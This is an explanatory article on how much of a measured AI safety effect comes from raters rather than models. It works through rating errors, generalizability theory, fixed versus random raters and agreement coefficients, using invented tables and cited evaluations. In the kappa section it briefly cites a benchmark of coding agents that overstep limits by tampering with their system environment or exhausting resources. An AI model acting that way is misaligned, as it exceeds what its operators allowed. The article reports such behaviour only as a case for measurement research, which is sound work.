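# How much of a measured AI safety effect comes from the raters rather than the model

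## What is a safety effect, and where do raters enter it?

Developers and outside researchers test AI models for unsafe behaviour by giving them prompts and examining the responses. A language model might explain how to build a weapon, deceive its user or encourage self-harm. Most such behaviour can't be measured directly, so a rater has to decide whether each response is unsafe. The rater can be a person, another language model or a simpler piece of software. A safety effect is a difference in the rated outcome between two models, or between two versions of one model, such as before and after extra safety training. Because the outcome is a rating, the difference can come from the models, the raters or both.

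### From a prompt to a reported difference

In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 with a system card, the report that developers publish on a new model's abilities and risks. One test in the card used harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages, and a grader decided whether each of the model's answers facilitated the harm. The share of harmless answers was 94.67% for Fable 5.1 and 96.34% for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's previous release, when both ran without a system prompt (the standing instructions a product puts before the user's message). The safety effect is the gap of 1.67 percentage points in favour of Opus 5.

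Most of that gap came from requests about illegal drugs. In one case Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose but gave specific details on how to make an injection safer. Many such responses actively discouraged drug use, but the grading flagged them for their procedural detail because Anthropic had made it "deliberately conservative" to see more kinds of failure. A harm reduction worker might have passed many of them. So the two models did behave differently, but how much of the difference is a loss of safety depends on what the grader counts as unsafe.

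*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) formally sets out the same path for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. A judge takes a prompt and a response and returns 1 for a successful attack or 0 for a failed one. The attack success rate is the average of those verdicts. The judge is a stand-in for the criterion the evaluator cares about, such as an expert's ruling on whether the response breaks a stated policy. Evaluators generally have no direct access to that criterion during the test.

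When a judge returns a score instead of a verdict, the evaluator also has to choose a cutoff. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied two cutoffs to one set of judgments on a scale from 1 to 5. A cutoff of 3 gave an attack success rate of 4.6%. Counting only the maximum score, which some published studies do, gave 1.3%.

### Who the raters are

Evaluators recruit crowd workers through online platforms, pay them by the task, and usually give them short written instructions. Domain experts know the subject or the policy, but are scarcer and more expensive. Evaluators often use the experts' labels as the reference for checking cheaper raters. For *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public benchmark of jailbreak attacks, three experts labelled pairs of prompts and responses and agreed with one another about 95% of the time.

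An LLM judge is a language model that rates another model's outputs. OpenAI used "LLM-based grading models" in its safety tests of GPT-5 to check whether responses were unsafe under its policies. An evaluation can use both LLM judges and human raters. In its July 2026 evaluation of Opus 5, Anthropic had a Claude model grade political even-handedness, while its policy experts read transcripts and described how Opus 5 behaved differently from an older model.

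Trained classifiers, such as Meta's Llama Guard, are models trained only to sort text into safe and unsafe. The cheapest option is a refusal-matching rule, which searches a response for stock phrases like "I cannot" and treats any response without one as compliance.

That shortcut can produce large errors. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks, compared a rule containing 31 phrases with the labels of two human annotators on 200 responses from 32 models. The humans found 94 refusals. The rule missed 41 of these, mostly because the model had declined in indirect language, and wrongly counted about four other responses as refusals. As a result, the share of responses that complied with the request was 53% by the human labels and 71.5% by the rule. In *JailbreakBench*, a rule-based judge matched the experts' labels in only 56.0% of cases.

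### Stating an effect, and stating a rater's errors

Suppose models A and B each answer the same 50 prompts, which makes 100 responses. Suppose also that we know which responses are truly unsafe, and that one rater reviews all 100 and flags those that look unsafe.

| | Unsafe, flagged | Unsafe, passed | Safe, flagged | Safe, passed | All flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8 | 2 | 8 | 32 | 16 of 50 |
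| Model B | 8 | 2 | 2 | 38 | 10 of 50 |
| Both | 16 | 4 | 10 | 70 | 26 of 100 |

The rater's sensitivity (also called recall or the true positive rate) is the share of truly unsafe responses that the rater flags: 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of truly safe responses that the rater passes: 70 of 80, or 87.5%. The rater flags the other 10 safe responses, a false positive rate of 12.5%. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are truly unsafe: 16 of 26, or 62%. Precision depends on how common unsafe responses are. When they are rare, even a rater with high specificity may flag mostly safe responses.

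An evaluator could report the effect in at least three ways:

- The difference in rates is 32% minus 20%, or 12 percentage points.
- The ratio of rates is 32 to 20, or 1.6.
- The standardized difference is the raw difference divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. With 1 for a flag and 0 for a pass, the standard deviation is about 0.43 and the standardized difference about 0.28.

Standardized differences are mainly useful for scores, since they put a half-point gap on a five-point scale and a five-point gap on a hundred-point scale into the same unit. But erratic raters increase the standard deviation, which shrinks the standardized difference even when the raw gap stays the same. Ratios also need care, because they depend on which outcome one counts. Anthropic's 1.67-point gap means that Fable 5.1 gave about 46% more harmful answers than Opus 5, or about 1.7% fewer harmless ones.

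In the table, each model truly gave 10 unsafe responses out of 50. There is no difference in safety at all. The whole gap of 12 points comes from the rater, who wrongly flags 8 of A's 40 safe responses and only 2 of B's. (With 50 responses per model a gap of this size could also be luck, so imagine the same proportions over many thousands.)

In real studies, the true labels are unknown. An item usually counts as "truly unsafe" because reference raters, often experts, labeled it unsafe, so the published sensitivity and specificity are only as reliable as those labels.

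### How raters move a result

Severity is a rater's general tendency to rate harshly or leniently. The clearest measurement of it comes from outside AI safety. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLM judges score 977 Portuguese school essays from 0 to 1,000. The harshest judge's average score was 219 points lower than the most lenient judge's on the same essays. All 12 judges' scores correlated about equally well with human scores, between .47 and .56, so checking correlations alone would not have revealed the gap.

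Evaluators sometimes choose a severity on purpose, and they may use "conservative" to mean either stricter or more lenient grading. Anthropic's conservative grading flags more responses. *JailbreakBench* also aimed to be conservative, but chose a judge that seldom flags harmless responses, accepting that this might lower the success rate of every attack.

If the same rater scores both models and is equally harsh to both, the rater's severity largely drops out of the difference between them. It does not drop out if the rater is harsher towards one model than the other, as in the invented table. This is called a rater-by-model interaction. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which a rule-based judge and a judge built on GPT-4 both often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses for harmful ones, an error that was rare with other models. They also show that a judge can be equally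 accurate on two systems and still distort the comparison. In their worked example, both systems truly fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of each system's outputs, but the expected measured attack success rates are 46% and 60%.

Raters can also disagree about particular responses while agreeing on the overall rate. *What Counts as Attack Success?* ran eight automatic evaluators over 1,040 responses from two Llama models under GCG, an attack that adds a computed string of characters to a request. All eight judged that the attack failed in 918 responses and succeeded in 10. They disagreed on the other 112, so their attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Human labellers counted 48 successes and OpenAI's moderation classifier counted 58, but only 13 responses were counted by both.

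Finally, a rater can score the same response differently on different occasions. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had an LLM judge score 30 responses five times each at several temperatures, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. The typical standard deviation of the five scores for one response was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. The average scores still ranked the responses in almost the same order, so the inconsistency here was mostly noise that averaging repeated scores would remove.

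Changes over months are harder to interpret. In July 2026 Anthropic reported a harmless rate of 98.51% for Claude Fable 5 with the system prompt of its consumer product, claude.ai. In September it reported 99.54% for the same model. That increase of 1.03 percentage points is more than half the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Anthropic attributed such shifts to "routine evaluation updates", which could mean new prompts or a new grader.

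### Crossed and nested designs

Whether severity cancels depends on which raters score which responses. In a crossed design, every rater scores every model's responses. Sunkavalli's study of the Portuguese essays similarly crosses judges with essays. All 12 judges scored every essay three times, so a difference in the essays they scored can't explain a gap between two judges.

In a nested design each model has its own raters, so harsh raters cannot be distinguished from an unsafe model. One example is ExploitGym, a test in Anthropic's September card that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. An automatic check confirms that the attack succeeded, and the model being evaluated then judges whether the attack used the intended flaw. A newer Claude could therefore score higher because it writes better attacks or because it approves more of them. The automatic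 check limits how much lenient judging can raise the score, and the test's designers validated the judging against cases that experts had audited, but the design by itself cannot separate the two explanations.

Comparisons between published reports are usually nested too, even if unintentionally. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the new model's rate of safe responses with that of GPT-5.6 Sol, and warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable because policies, graders and datasets change. This caution applies even more to comparing an OpenAI figure with an Anthropic one.

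### Two meanings of the rater's share

Measurement specialists call a measurement reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings are consistent but wrong. An LLM judge can also be consistently wrong. Sunkavalli found that averaging repeated calls to a judge made its scores more stable but not more accurate. Agreement between two judges doesn't show that they are accurate either, since they may share a bias.

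The question of how much of a safety effect comes from the raters therefore has two meanings, and they call for different evidence.

One question is how much of the uncertainty in a safety effect comes from the raters. If researchers repeated a study with new prompts, responses and raters, the measured effect would vary, and some of that variation would be due to the change of raters. Statisticians can estimate the raters' share by splitting the variance into components. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, did this for 141 responses to prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate, and attributed 73% of the variance in the average safety score to terms involving the three LLM judges. That figure does not carry over to a comparison of two models, because the largest part of it, 43.8%, is the judges' overall difference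 in severity, much of which would cancel if the same judges rated both models.

The other meaning is how much of the effect would vanish or reverse if different but equally acceptable raters had judged the same responses. This is a matter of bias. In the invented table, the whole effect would vanish, because a rater who passed 95% of safe responses from both models would have found no gap.

A study can have a large systematic error from its raters and little random error, or the reverse. If the rater in the table is a single LLM judge at temperature 0 and each model gets 10,000 prompts, the measured effect is 12 points, with a 95% confidence interval of little more than one point either way. Running the judge again would confirm the result, even though the effect comes entirely from the judge. If a handful of crowd workers, some strict and some lenient, instead rate randomly assigned responses,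 the effect might be 5 points one week and 20 the next, yet average out to the right value over many repetitions. Adding raters would fix the crowd study, but adding prompts to the judge study would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value.

How much of an effect comes from the raters therefore depends on which raters count as equally acceptable. Few evaluators would defend a classifier that misses 35 of 48 successful attacks, so the full spread from 1.9% to 7.7% overstates how far a reasonable change of rater would move that result. Anthropic's drug responses are a harder case, because a strict grader and a harm-reduction specialist could both apply their standards correctly and still disagree. Hiring more graders to apply the strict standard would make the 1.67-point estimate more precise, but it wouldn't show whether the specialist would have found a gap.

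## How can the variation in ratings be divided between models, prompts and raters?

Ratings in a safety test vary because some models give more unsafe responses than others, some prompts draw unsafe responses from almost any model, and some raters are stricter than others. Generalizability theory, or G-theory, is a statistical method for estimating how much each source contributes. Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser set it out in a 1963 paper subtitled "A liberalization of reliability theory". According to Brennan and Liao's *Generalizability Theory References* (2020), most researchers date it from a 1972 monograph by Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam, *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*. Brennan's textbook *Generalizability Theory* (2001) is a standard source for the formulas.

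Classical reliability theory treats a score as a true value plus a single error term. Cronbach and colleagues split that error by cause, so that a researcher can see whether adding raters or adding prompts would reduce it more.

The researcher must first decide which raters and prompts would be acceptable substitutes for the ones in the study. If any trained annotator applying the same policy would do, a model's "universe score" is the average rating it would get from all such annotators on all acceptable prompts. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, stresses that statistics can't settle this choice. If someone rewords a judge's instructions and adds a criterion, the judge becomes a different instrument, and its disagreement with the old one is not error.

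### The parts of a rating

In a design that fully crosses models, prompts and raters, each rating is a sum:

rating = mean + model + prompt + rater + model×prompt + model×rater + prompt×rater + residual

A rating is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, so the mean is the overall share of responses flagged. Every other term is a deviation from the mean that averages zero, and its variance is called a variance component. The components in the table are invented. They add up to 0.166, the variance of yes/no ratings when raters flag about 21% of responses.

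| Term | Meaning in a safety test | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Some models give more unsafe responses overall | 0.0225 |
| Prompt | Some prompts draw unsafe responses from most models | 0.03 |
| Rater | Severity: some raters flag more than others | 0.0025 |
| Model×prompt | A model does unusually badly or well on a particular prompt | 0.04 |
| Model×rater | A rater is harsher towards one model than towards another | 0.0009 |
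| Prompt×rater | A rater is stricter on some topics, whichever model answered | 0.01 |
| Residual | A rater's reaction to one particular response, and noise | 0.06 |

Variance components are easier to interpret as standard deviations, which are their square roots. A rater component of 0.0025 gives a standard deviation of 0.05, so a typical rater's overall flag rate is about 5 percentage points above or below the average. The standard deviation for the model×rater component is 3 percentage points.

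Severity and the model×rater interaction are easy to confuse because both come from the raters. Here is the share of responses each rater flagged in two imaginary panels of three raters.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel X, model A | 30% | 22% | 14% | 22% |
| Panel X, model B | 20% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| Panel Y, model A | 30% | 22% | 14% | 22% |
| Panel Y, model B | 10% | 12% | 14% | 12% |

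The averages are the same in both panels. In panel X, the raters differ a lot in severity, but all of them find a gap of 10 points, so a fourth rater would probably find a similar one. In panel Y, the raters find gaps of 20, 10 and 0 points, so it is much harder to predict what a fourth rater would find.

### Estimating the components

A G-study is the study that estimates the variance components. The classical method is analysis of variance. The researcher computes a mean square for each term, which measures how much the ratings vary along it, and sets it equal to the value the theory predicts. Huebner, Skar and Huang, in *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, give a tutorial on the method. For the model×rater term with P prompts, the expected mean square is

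σ²(residual) + P × σ²(model×rater)

where σ² stands for a variance component. The researcher subtracts the residual mean square and divides by P. When the true component is small the answer can come out negative, and researchers usually set it to zero.

The modern alternative is restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which finds the variances that make the observed ratings most probable, after allowing for the mean also being an estimate. It handles missing ratings better, and these are common when an LLM judge returns something unreadable. Kishore compared the two methods on simulated data, in which three LLM raters each scored 120 short texts under four wordings of the instructions, five times per wording. The two methods' estimates agreed to three decimal places. Deleting 3% of the ratings at random changed none of the REML estimates by more than 0.001.

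Kishore's repeated scoring also allowed the residual to be split into two parts. If each rater scores each response only once, an odd rating could reflect either the rater's consistent view of that response or chance, and the two can't be separated. In the simulation, run-to-run variation made up 6.7% of the variance, and disagreement between the LLMs about particular texts made up 9.5%. Rerunning the same judge would have measured only the run-to-run variation.

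### Relative error, absolute error and the two coefficients

A D-study uses the estimated components to predict how precise some other design would be. Suppose P prompts and R raters. Relative error is the error that can change the order of the models or the distances between them:

relative error variance = σ²(model×prompt)/P + σ²(model×rater)/R + σ²(residual)/(P×R)

Absolute error also includes whatever moves every model's score up or down together:

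absolute error variance = relative error variance + σ²(prompt)/P + σ²(rater)/R + σ²(prompt×rater)/(P×R)

A developer who says that fewer than 5% of a model's responses are unsafe needs to consider absolute error, because a lenient rater could produce that figure. To say that one model is safer than another, the developer only needs to consider relative error.

Each kind of error has its own coefficient, running from 0 to 1:

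- generalizability coefficient = σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + relative error variance]
- dependability coefficient = σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + absolute error variance]

With the invented variance components, 500 prompts and one rater, the generalizability coefficient is .95 and the dependability coefficient is .86. A D-study predicts that with five raters they would be .99 and .96.

Which variation counts as error depends on the conditions a score is meant to generalize across. In Kishore's simulation, repeated runs of a single LLM with a single wording agreed closely, with a typical coefficient of .93. When scores were meant to generalize across LLMs and wordings, a single score had a generalizability coefficient of .74 and a dependability coefficient of .67.

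Even the generalizability coefficient can mislead in safety work, because it depends on how much the models differ. The .95 above comes from a group of models whose true rates have a standard deviation of 15 points. If an evaluator compared only similar models, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the coefficient would drop to .45 with the same raters and prompts. A high coefficient on a leaderboard of very good and very bad models is therefore weak evidence that the evaluation can separate the top two.

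### The error in a difference between two models

A safety effect is a difference, so the useful quantity is the standard error of that difference. When one rater scores models A and B on the same prompt, both ratings contain the same mean, prompt effect, rater severity and prompt×rater effect, so subtracting one rating from the other cancels these terms. The result is the real difference between the models, plus differences in the model×prompt, model×rater and residual terms.

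Each of these leftovers is a difference between two independent quantities, so its variance is twice the component. Averaging over P prompts and R raters gives

variance of the difference = 2 × [σ²(model×prompt)/P + σ²(model×rater)/R + σ²(residual)/(P×R)]

which is twice the relative error variance. More prompts reduce the first and last terms. They do nothing to the middle one, because a rater who leans towards model A leans that way on prompt 5,000 as much as on prompt 1.

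Now let each model have its own R raters, with the prompts still shared. Severity no longer cancels, and neither does a rater's strictness on particular topics:

variance of the difference = 2 × [σ²(model×prompt)/P + (σ²(rater) + σ²(model×rater))/R + (σ²(prompt×rater) + σ²(residual))/(P×R)]

If the models also answer different prompts, σ²(prompt)/P is added back inside the brackets, and the total is twice the absolute error variance. This is roughly the situation when someone compares figures from two developers' reports.

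Suppose an evaluator measures an effect of 6 percentage points. The standard errors below come from the components in the table. The z value is the effect divided by its standard error, and researchers conventionally call an effect significant when z exceeds 1.96.

| Design | Standard error | z for a 6-point effect |
|---|---|---|
| 500 prompts, one rater, model×rater term ignored | 2.0 points | 3.0 |
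| 500 prompts, one rater | 4.7 points | 1.3 |
| 5,000 prompts, one rater | 4.3 points | 1.4 |
| 500 prompts, five raters | 2.4 points | 2.5 |
| 500 prompts, a different single rater for each model | 8.5 points | 0.7 |

With 500 prompts and one rater, the squared standard error is 2 × (0.04/500 + 0.0009/1 + 0.06/500) = 0.0022, which gives a standard error of 4.7 points. Leaving out the rater term, 0.0009, gives 0.0004 and a standard error of 2.0 points. An effect with z = 3.0 when that term is left out could therefore easily be due to the choice of rater. Using ten times as many prompts would barely reduce the full standard error, which cannot fall below 4.2 points with a single rater. Keeping 500 prompts and adding four raters would cut the standard error by about half.

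The model×rater component is about half of one percent of the variance in single ratings, the smallest entry in the table. But it accounts for 82% of the error variance in the comparison with 500 prompts and one rater, and 98% with 5,000 prompts, because averaging over prompts removes most of the other error but does not reduce this component. Even a careful breakdown of single ratings can therefore make the raters look unimportant when they are the main source of uncertainty about the effect.

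The conclusion is sensitive to how much raters vary in their leanings towards particular models. If these leanings had a standard deviation of 1 point instead of 3, the standard error with one rater and 500 prompts would be 2.4 points, and the 6-point effect would be significant.

### Are the raters a sample?

All of these calculations treat the raters as random, meaning as a sample from a wider population of raters who could have done the job. An evaluator can instead treat them as fixed and draw a conclusion about these raters only. Researchers have argued over the same choice for fifty years, mostly about the words used in experiments.

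Psychologists of language typically show many people a small set of words and compare, say, reaction times to two kinds of word. Before the 1970s they treated the people as a random sample and the words as fixed. Clark objected in 1973 that words have peculiarities just as people do, so an effect might come from the particular words in the experiment. He called this mistake the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". *Generalizing across stimuli as well as subjects* (Chang and Lane, 2016) explains that ignoring the variation among words makes the false-positive rate approach 100% as the number of people grows.

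Safety evaluations usually have many prompts and few raters, so the raters correspond to the words in Clark's argument. Suppose two models are equally safe, and an evaluator compares them using 500 prompts and one rater but ignores the model×rater term. The evaluator will call any gap above 3.9 points significant. With the components above, a gap that large would appear in about 40% of such studies if each drew a new rater. With 5,000 prompts, the threshold falls to 1.2 points but the real error barely changes, so the false-positive rate rises to 77%.

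Messing found the same pattern in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote. Messing tested how often ordinary 95% confidence intervals from a single judge and wording contained the average result across three LLM judges and five wordings of their instructions. Coverage was reasonably good with 100 matches per sample but only 78% with 2,000, because the intervals had narrowed around the result from one judge and wording.

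As a remedy, Clark proposed a test statistic that treated both people and words as random. Judd, Westfall and Kenny brought the argument to social psychology in 2012 and recommended mixed models, which estimate both kinds of variation together. Their later review, *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, classifies designs by whether the two random factors are crossed or nested. Researchers outside the study of language have adopted mixed models unevenly. Chang and Lane looked at two 2015 issues of an experimental psychology journal and found that only 12 of the 34 articles that aimed to generalize over both people and stimuli used a suitable mixed model.

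A statistical model of the ratings needs a term for how raters differ in their response to the AI models (model×rater), as well as one for each rater's overall severity. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, showed by simulation that a mixed model which lets people differ in their overall level, but not in their response to the treatment, can have a "catastrophically high" false-positive rate. A safety analysis with a severity term but no model×rater term has the same flaw. Accounting for severity removes noise and makes the effect look more certain, but the analysis still leaves out the rater differences that could undermine the effect. It would treat panels X and Y as equally good evidence.

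A crossed design doesn't remove all the variation due to words or raters either. Some psychologists took a 1999 paper by Raaijmakers and colleagues to mean that variation between words no longer matters if the same words appear in every condition, but Raaijmakers called that reading "absolutely untrue" in 2003. Using the same words prevents poorly matched words from biasing the comparison, but doesn't show that other words would give the same result. Similarly, having the same raters judge both models removes differences in their severity from the comparison, but leaves the model×rater interaction, the extent to which raters differ in how they compare the models.

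Tests can also be too cautious. In simulations, Forster and Dickinson's *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* found that ignoring one source of variation could raise the false-positive rate at least tenfold in extreme cases. It also found that Clark's tests were very conservative when that variation was small. Barr and colleagues did not find this problem in mixed models with all the relevant terms.

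### The case for fixed raters

The strongest reason to doubt the random-rater analysis is that evaluators choose three or four LLM judges because those models are capable, cheap or already in use, rather than drawing them from a population. Messing treats judges as fixed because researchers select them "with intent" and generally don't want to generalize to a population of models. In contrast, *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats seven AI raters of student writing as random, on the grounds that they represent a larger universe of possible raters.

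*Stimulus Plots* (Simonsohn, Montealegre and Evangelidis, 2025) disputes the sampling view, though for experimental materials rather than raters. It argues that experimenters should choose stimuli to rule out rival explanations, that five to ten can be enough, and that the most important question is then whether the stimuli give consistent results. One study it reanalyses used 20 pairs of stories to test whether people find it more acceptable to reveal a secret misdeed if it was intentional. The average effect was clear, but nearly half the pairs showed no effect. The largest effect came from a story about self-harm, where readers may have wanted to get the person help.

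The same approach works for a small panel of judges. An evaluator can report the gap between the models according to each judge, then investigate any judge whose gap differs from the others. For panel Y, three gaps of 20, 10 and 0 points are more informative than an average of 10 with a wide interval. Investigating could also let the evaluator correct errors that a variance formula would leave in place, such as a judge mistaking a model's style of refusal for compliance.

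Treating raters as fixed reduces the error because, as Huebner and colleagues explain, the interaction between a fixed source of variation and the thing measured counts toward the universe score instead of the error. In Kishore's simulation, averaging one score from each combination of three LLMs and four wordings gave a generalizability coefficient of .93 with the LLMs treated as random and .98 with them treated as fixed. The ratings were the same in both cases, but the higher coefficient applies only to scores from these three LLMs, not to scores from capable LLM raters in general.

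In the worked example, with 500 prompts and one rater, the correct standard error is 2.0 points for the claim that this rater flags model A more often than model B, and 4.7 points for the claim that raters like this one do. Treating the rater as fixed gives the smaller standard error, but it counts the rater's leaning towards a model as part of the effect rather than removing it.

Whether to treat raters as fixed or random should depend on the claim. Crowd workers recruited from a large pool are close to a random sample, and readers are unlikely to care which five took part. If a company's policy is to block whatever one named classifier flags, that classifier can reasonably be treated as fixed. A few commercial LLMs used as judges fall in between. They aren't a sample of any larger population, and they may miss the same problems because their training data overlap. But a reader who sees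 "model A is less safe than model B" will take it as a statement about the models and expect another competent judge to agree. *The generalizability crisis* makes the same criticism of psychology, where researchers draw broad verbal conclusions from analyses that hold only for particular stimuli and tasks. An evaluator who prefers fixed judges should name them in the claim and show each one's result.

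### What the method can't supply

A study with one rater cannot estimate the model×rater component, because its data cannot separate the rater's leaning toward a model from the difference between the models. The estimate has to come from another source, such as a pilot study in which several raters judge the same responses.

Even with several raters, estimates of the rater components are rough. In Kishore's simulation, the component for differences in severity among three LLMs was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. For a comparison of two models with five raters and many prompts, an estimated standard deviation of 3 points for the model×rater term would be compatible with a true value from about 1.8 to 8.6 points. With five raters and 500 prompts, this uncertainty would raise the z needed for significance from 1.96 to roughly 2.3 if the components were estimated from the same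 data. The 6-point effect has a z of 2.5, slightly above that threshold.

Including more models in the pilot would narrow this interval, to about 2.4 to 3.9 points with ten models and five raters. But this assumes that raters' leanings are about equally large for all models. If judges misread one model in particular, as happened with Claude 2.1, an average over ten models would understate the problem for any comparison involving that model. Messing's framework doesn't estimate interactions between the tested model and the judge, as Messing acknowledges.

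G-theory also can't detect an error that all raters share. Kishore built one into the simulation by making all three LLMs reward longer texts more than human raters did. The analysis treated the extra variation as real differences between texts, and the coefficients went up. In a safety comparison, if every judge rates long answers as less safe and model A writes longer ones, the bias ends up in the model term.

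For yes/no ratings, the size of each component depends on the scale. Stanford AIMS Lab decomposes the variation on the log-odds scale, where effects can be added without predicting rates below 0% or above 100%. Suppose a standard rater flags 20% of model A's responses and 10% of model B's. A stricter rater whose log-odds of flagging are 0.5 higher for both models would flag about 29% and 15%. On the log-odds scale, the raters differ only in severity, so there is no model×rater interaction. In percentage points, the gap between the models grows from 10 to 14, so some of the difference in severity is counted as a model×rater interaction.

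Each source's share of the variance can change with the scale, even when the ratings stay the same. Messing attributed 2.7% of the variance in scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, to terms involving the wording of the prompt. On the log-odds scale, the same terms accounted for 6.1%. An evaluator who reports a safety effect in percentage points needs the variance components on that scale too, because the effect's standard error must be calculated on the same scale as the effect.

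## What do kappa and the intraclass correlation show, and what do they miss?

Estimating variance components takes several raters and some planning, so evaluators more often check their raters with a single measure of agreement. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes how researchers commonly compare an LLM judge with a small sample of human ratings, report a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, and treat a high value as justification for analysing the judge's ratings as if people had given them. Kappa is used for categories, such as safe and unsafe, while researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC) for scores.

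### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two raters read the same 1,000 responses and flag the unsafe ones.

| | Rater 2 flags | Rater 2 passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 flags | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Rater 1 passes | 20 | 920 | 940 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

They agree on 960 responses, or 96%. But two raters who each flagged a random 6% without reading anything would also agree most of the time. Both would flag 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36% of responses and both would pass 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36%, which makes 88.72% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, measures how far the raters got from chance towards perfect agreement:

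kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.96 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) = 0.65. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

Now suppose unsafe responses are much more common. Both raters flag 480 responses, both pass another 480, and each flags 20 that the other passes. They still disagree on 40 responses and agree on 96%, but chance agreement is now only 50%, so kappa rises to 0.92.

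Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree, which Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990) described as the first of two paradoxes in *High agreement but low Kappa*. In an example from *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, two examiners rated 60 eyes "breeding yes" or "breeding no". They agreed on 53, or 88%, but 52 of those were "yes", and kappa was 0.18. Rearranging the 53 agreements into 27 "yes" and 26 "no" raised kappa to 0.77.

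The second paradox is that kappa can be higher for raters who differ in severity than for raters who don't, even when both pairs agree equally often. Suppose two raters each flag 250 of 1,000 responses, with 100 in common. They agree on 70% of the responses and have a kappa of 0.20. In another pair, one rater flags 400 responses and the other flags only 100, all of them among the 400. This pair also agrees on 70%, but its kappa is 0.29, even though swapping one rater for the other would cut the attack success rate from 40% to 10%. *On Marginal Dependencies of the 2 × 2 Kappa* explains that raters with similar flag rates would agree more often by chance, so the same observed agreement gives them a lower kappa.

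Safety evaluations often run into the first paradox because well-trained models rarely do the worst things they are tested for. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) is a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits. Its judge, Gemini-3-Flash, had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on improper file reading, but −0.01 on tampering with the system environment and −0.02 on exhausting resources. The paper attributes the low values to the rarity of those violations, which makes chance agreement almost total.

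That explanation is only partly reassuring. If the humans flagged 2% of cases overall, a negative kappa means they flagged fewer than 2% of the cases the judge flagged. Either the judge and the humans were finding different violations, or there were too few violations to tell. In both cases, the high raw agreement gives no evidence that the judge can recognise a violation.

Large gaps between raw agreement and kappa also occur where no category is rare. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 LLM judges on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers. The best judge by kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the human choice 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. Correcting for chance explains only part of this gap, since 84.9% agreement on an evenly balanced choice between two answers gives a kappa of 0.70. The rest is probably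 because the 84.9% leaves out comparisons that people had called ties. Two agreement figures for the same judge may therefore cover different items.

### Other ways to correct for chance

Most of kappa's rivals keep its formula and change the estimate of chance agreement.

Scott's pi uses one flag rate for both raters, the average of their two rates. In the main table both raters flag 6%, so pi equals kappa. For the pair who flagged 40% and 10%, the average is 25% and pi is 0.20, the same as for the pair who both flagged 25%. Pi therefore avoids the second paradox but not the first. Moons and Vandervieren (2023) explain in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one-or-more (hierarchical) nominal categories* that Fleiss' kappa extends pi to more than two raters.

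Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

When no verdicts are missing, Krippendorff's alpha is pi with a small-sample adjustment, and the two differ by less than 0.001 in the main table. Alpha is more flexible because it can handle any number of raters, missing ratings, and partial disagreements, where scores of 4 and 5 count as closer than scores of 1 and 5.

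The prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) fixes chance agreement at 50%, whatever the base rate. For two categories, it equals twice the observed agreement minus 1, which is 0.92 here.

Gwet introduced AC1 in *Computing inter‐rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008). The idea behind it is that raters don't guess on every item. They classify easy cases correctly and guess only on hard ones. Gwet estimated the share of hard cases from how evenly the raters used the two categories, which gives

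chance agreement = 2 × flag rate × pass rate

In the main table, the chance agreement for AC1 is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.11, so AC1 is (0.96 − 0.11) / (1 − 0.11), or 0.95 when calculated from the unrounded inputs.

| Coefficient | Chance agreement at 6% flagged | 96% agreement, 6% flagged | 96% agreement, 50% flagged | Both raters flag 6% at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa, pi and alpha | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0 |
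| PABAK | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| AC1 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

The last column shows the main objection to PABAK and AC1. Two raters who flag responses at random get an AC1 of 0.87 because they both pass nearly everything. Menzner and Leidner (2026) make this point about both coefficients in *Multi-Label Agreement*. They also cite Vach and Gerke's argument that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the quantity being estimated rather than fixing kappa.

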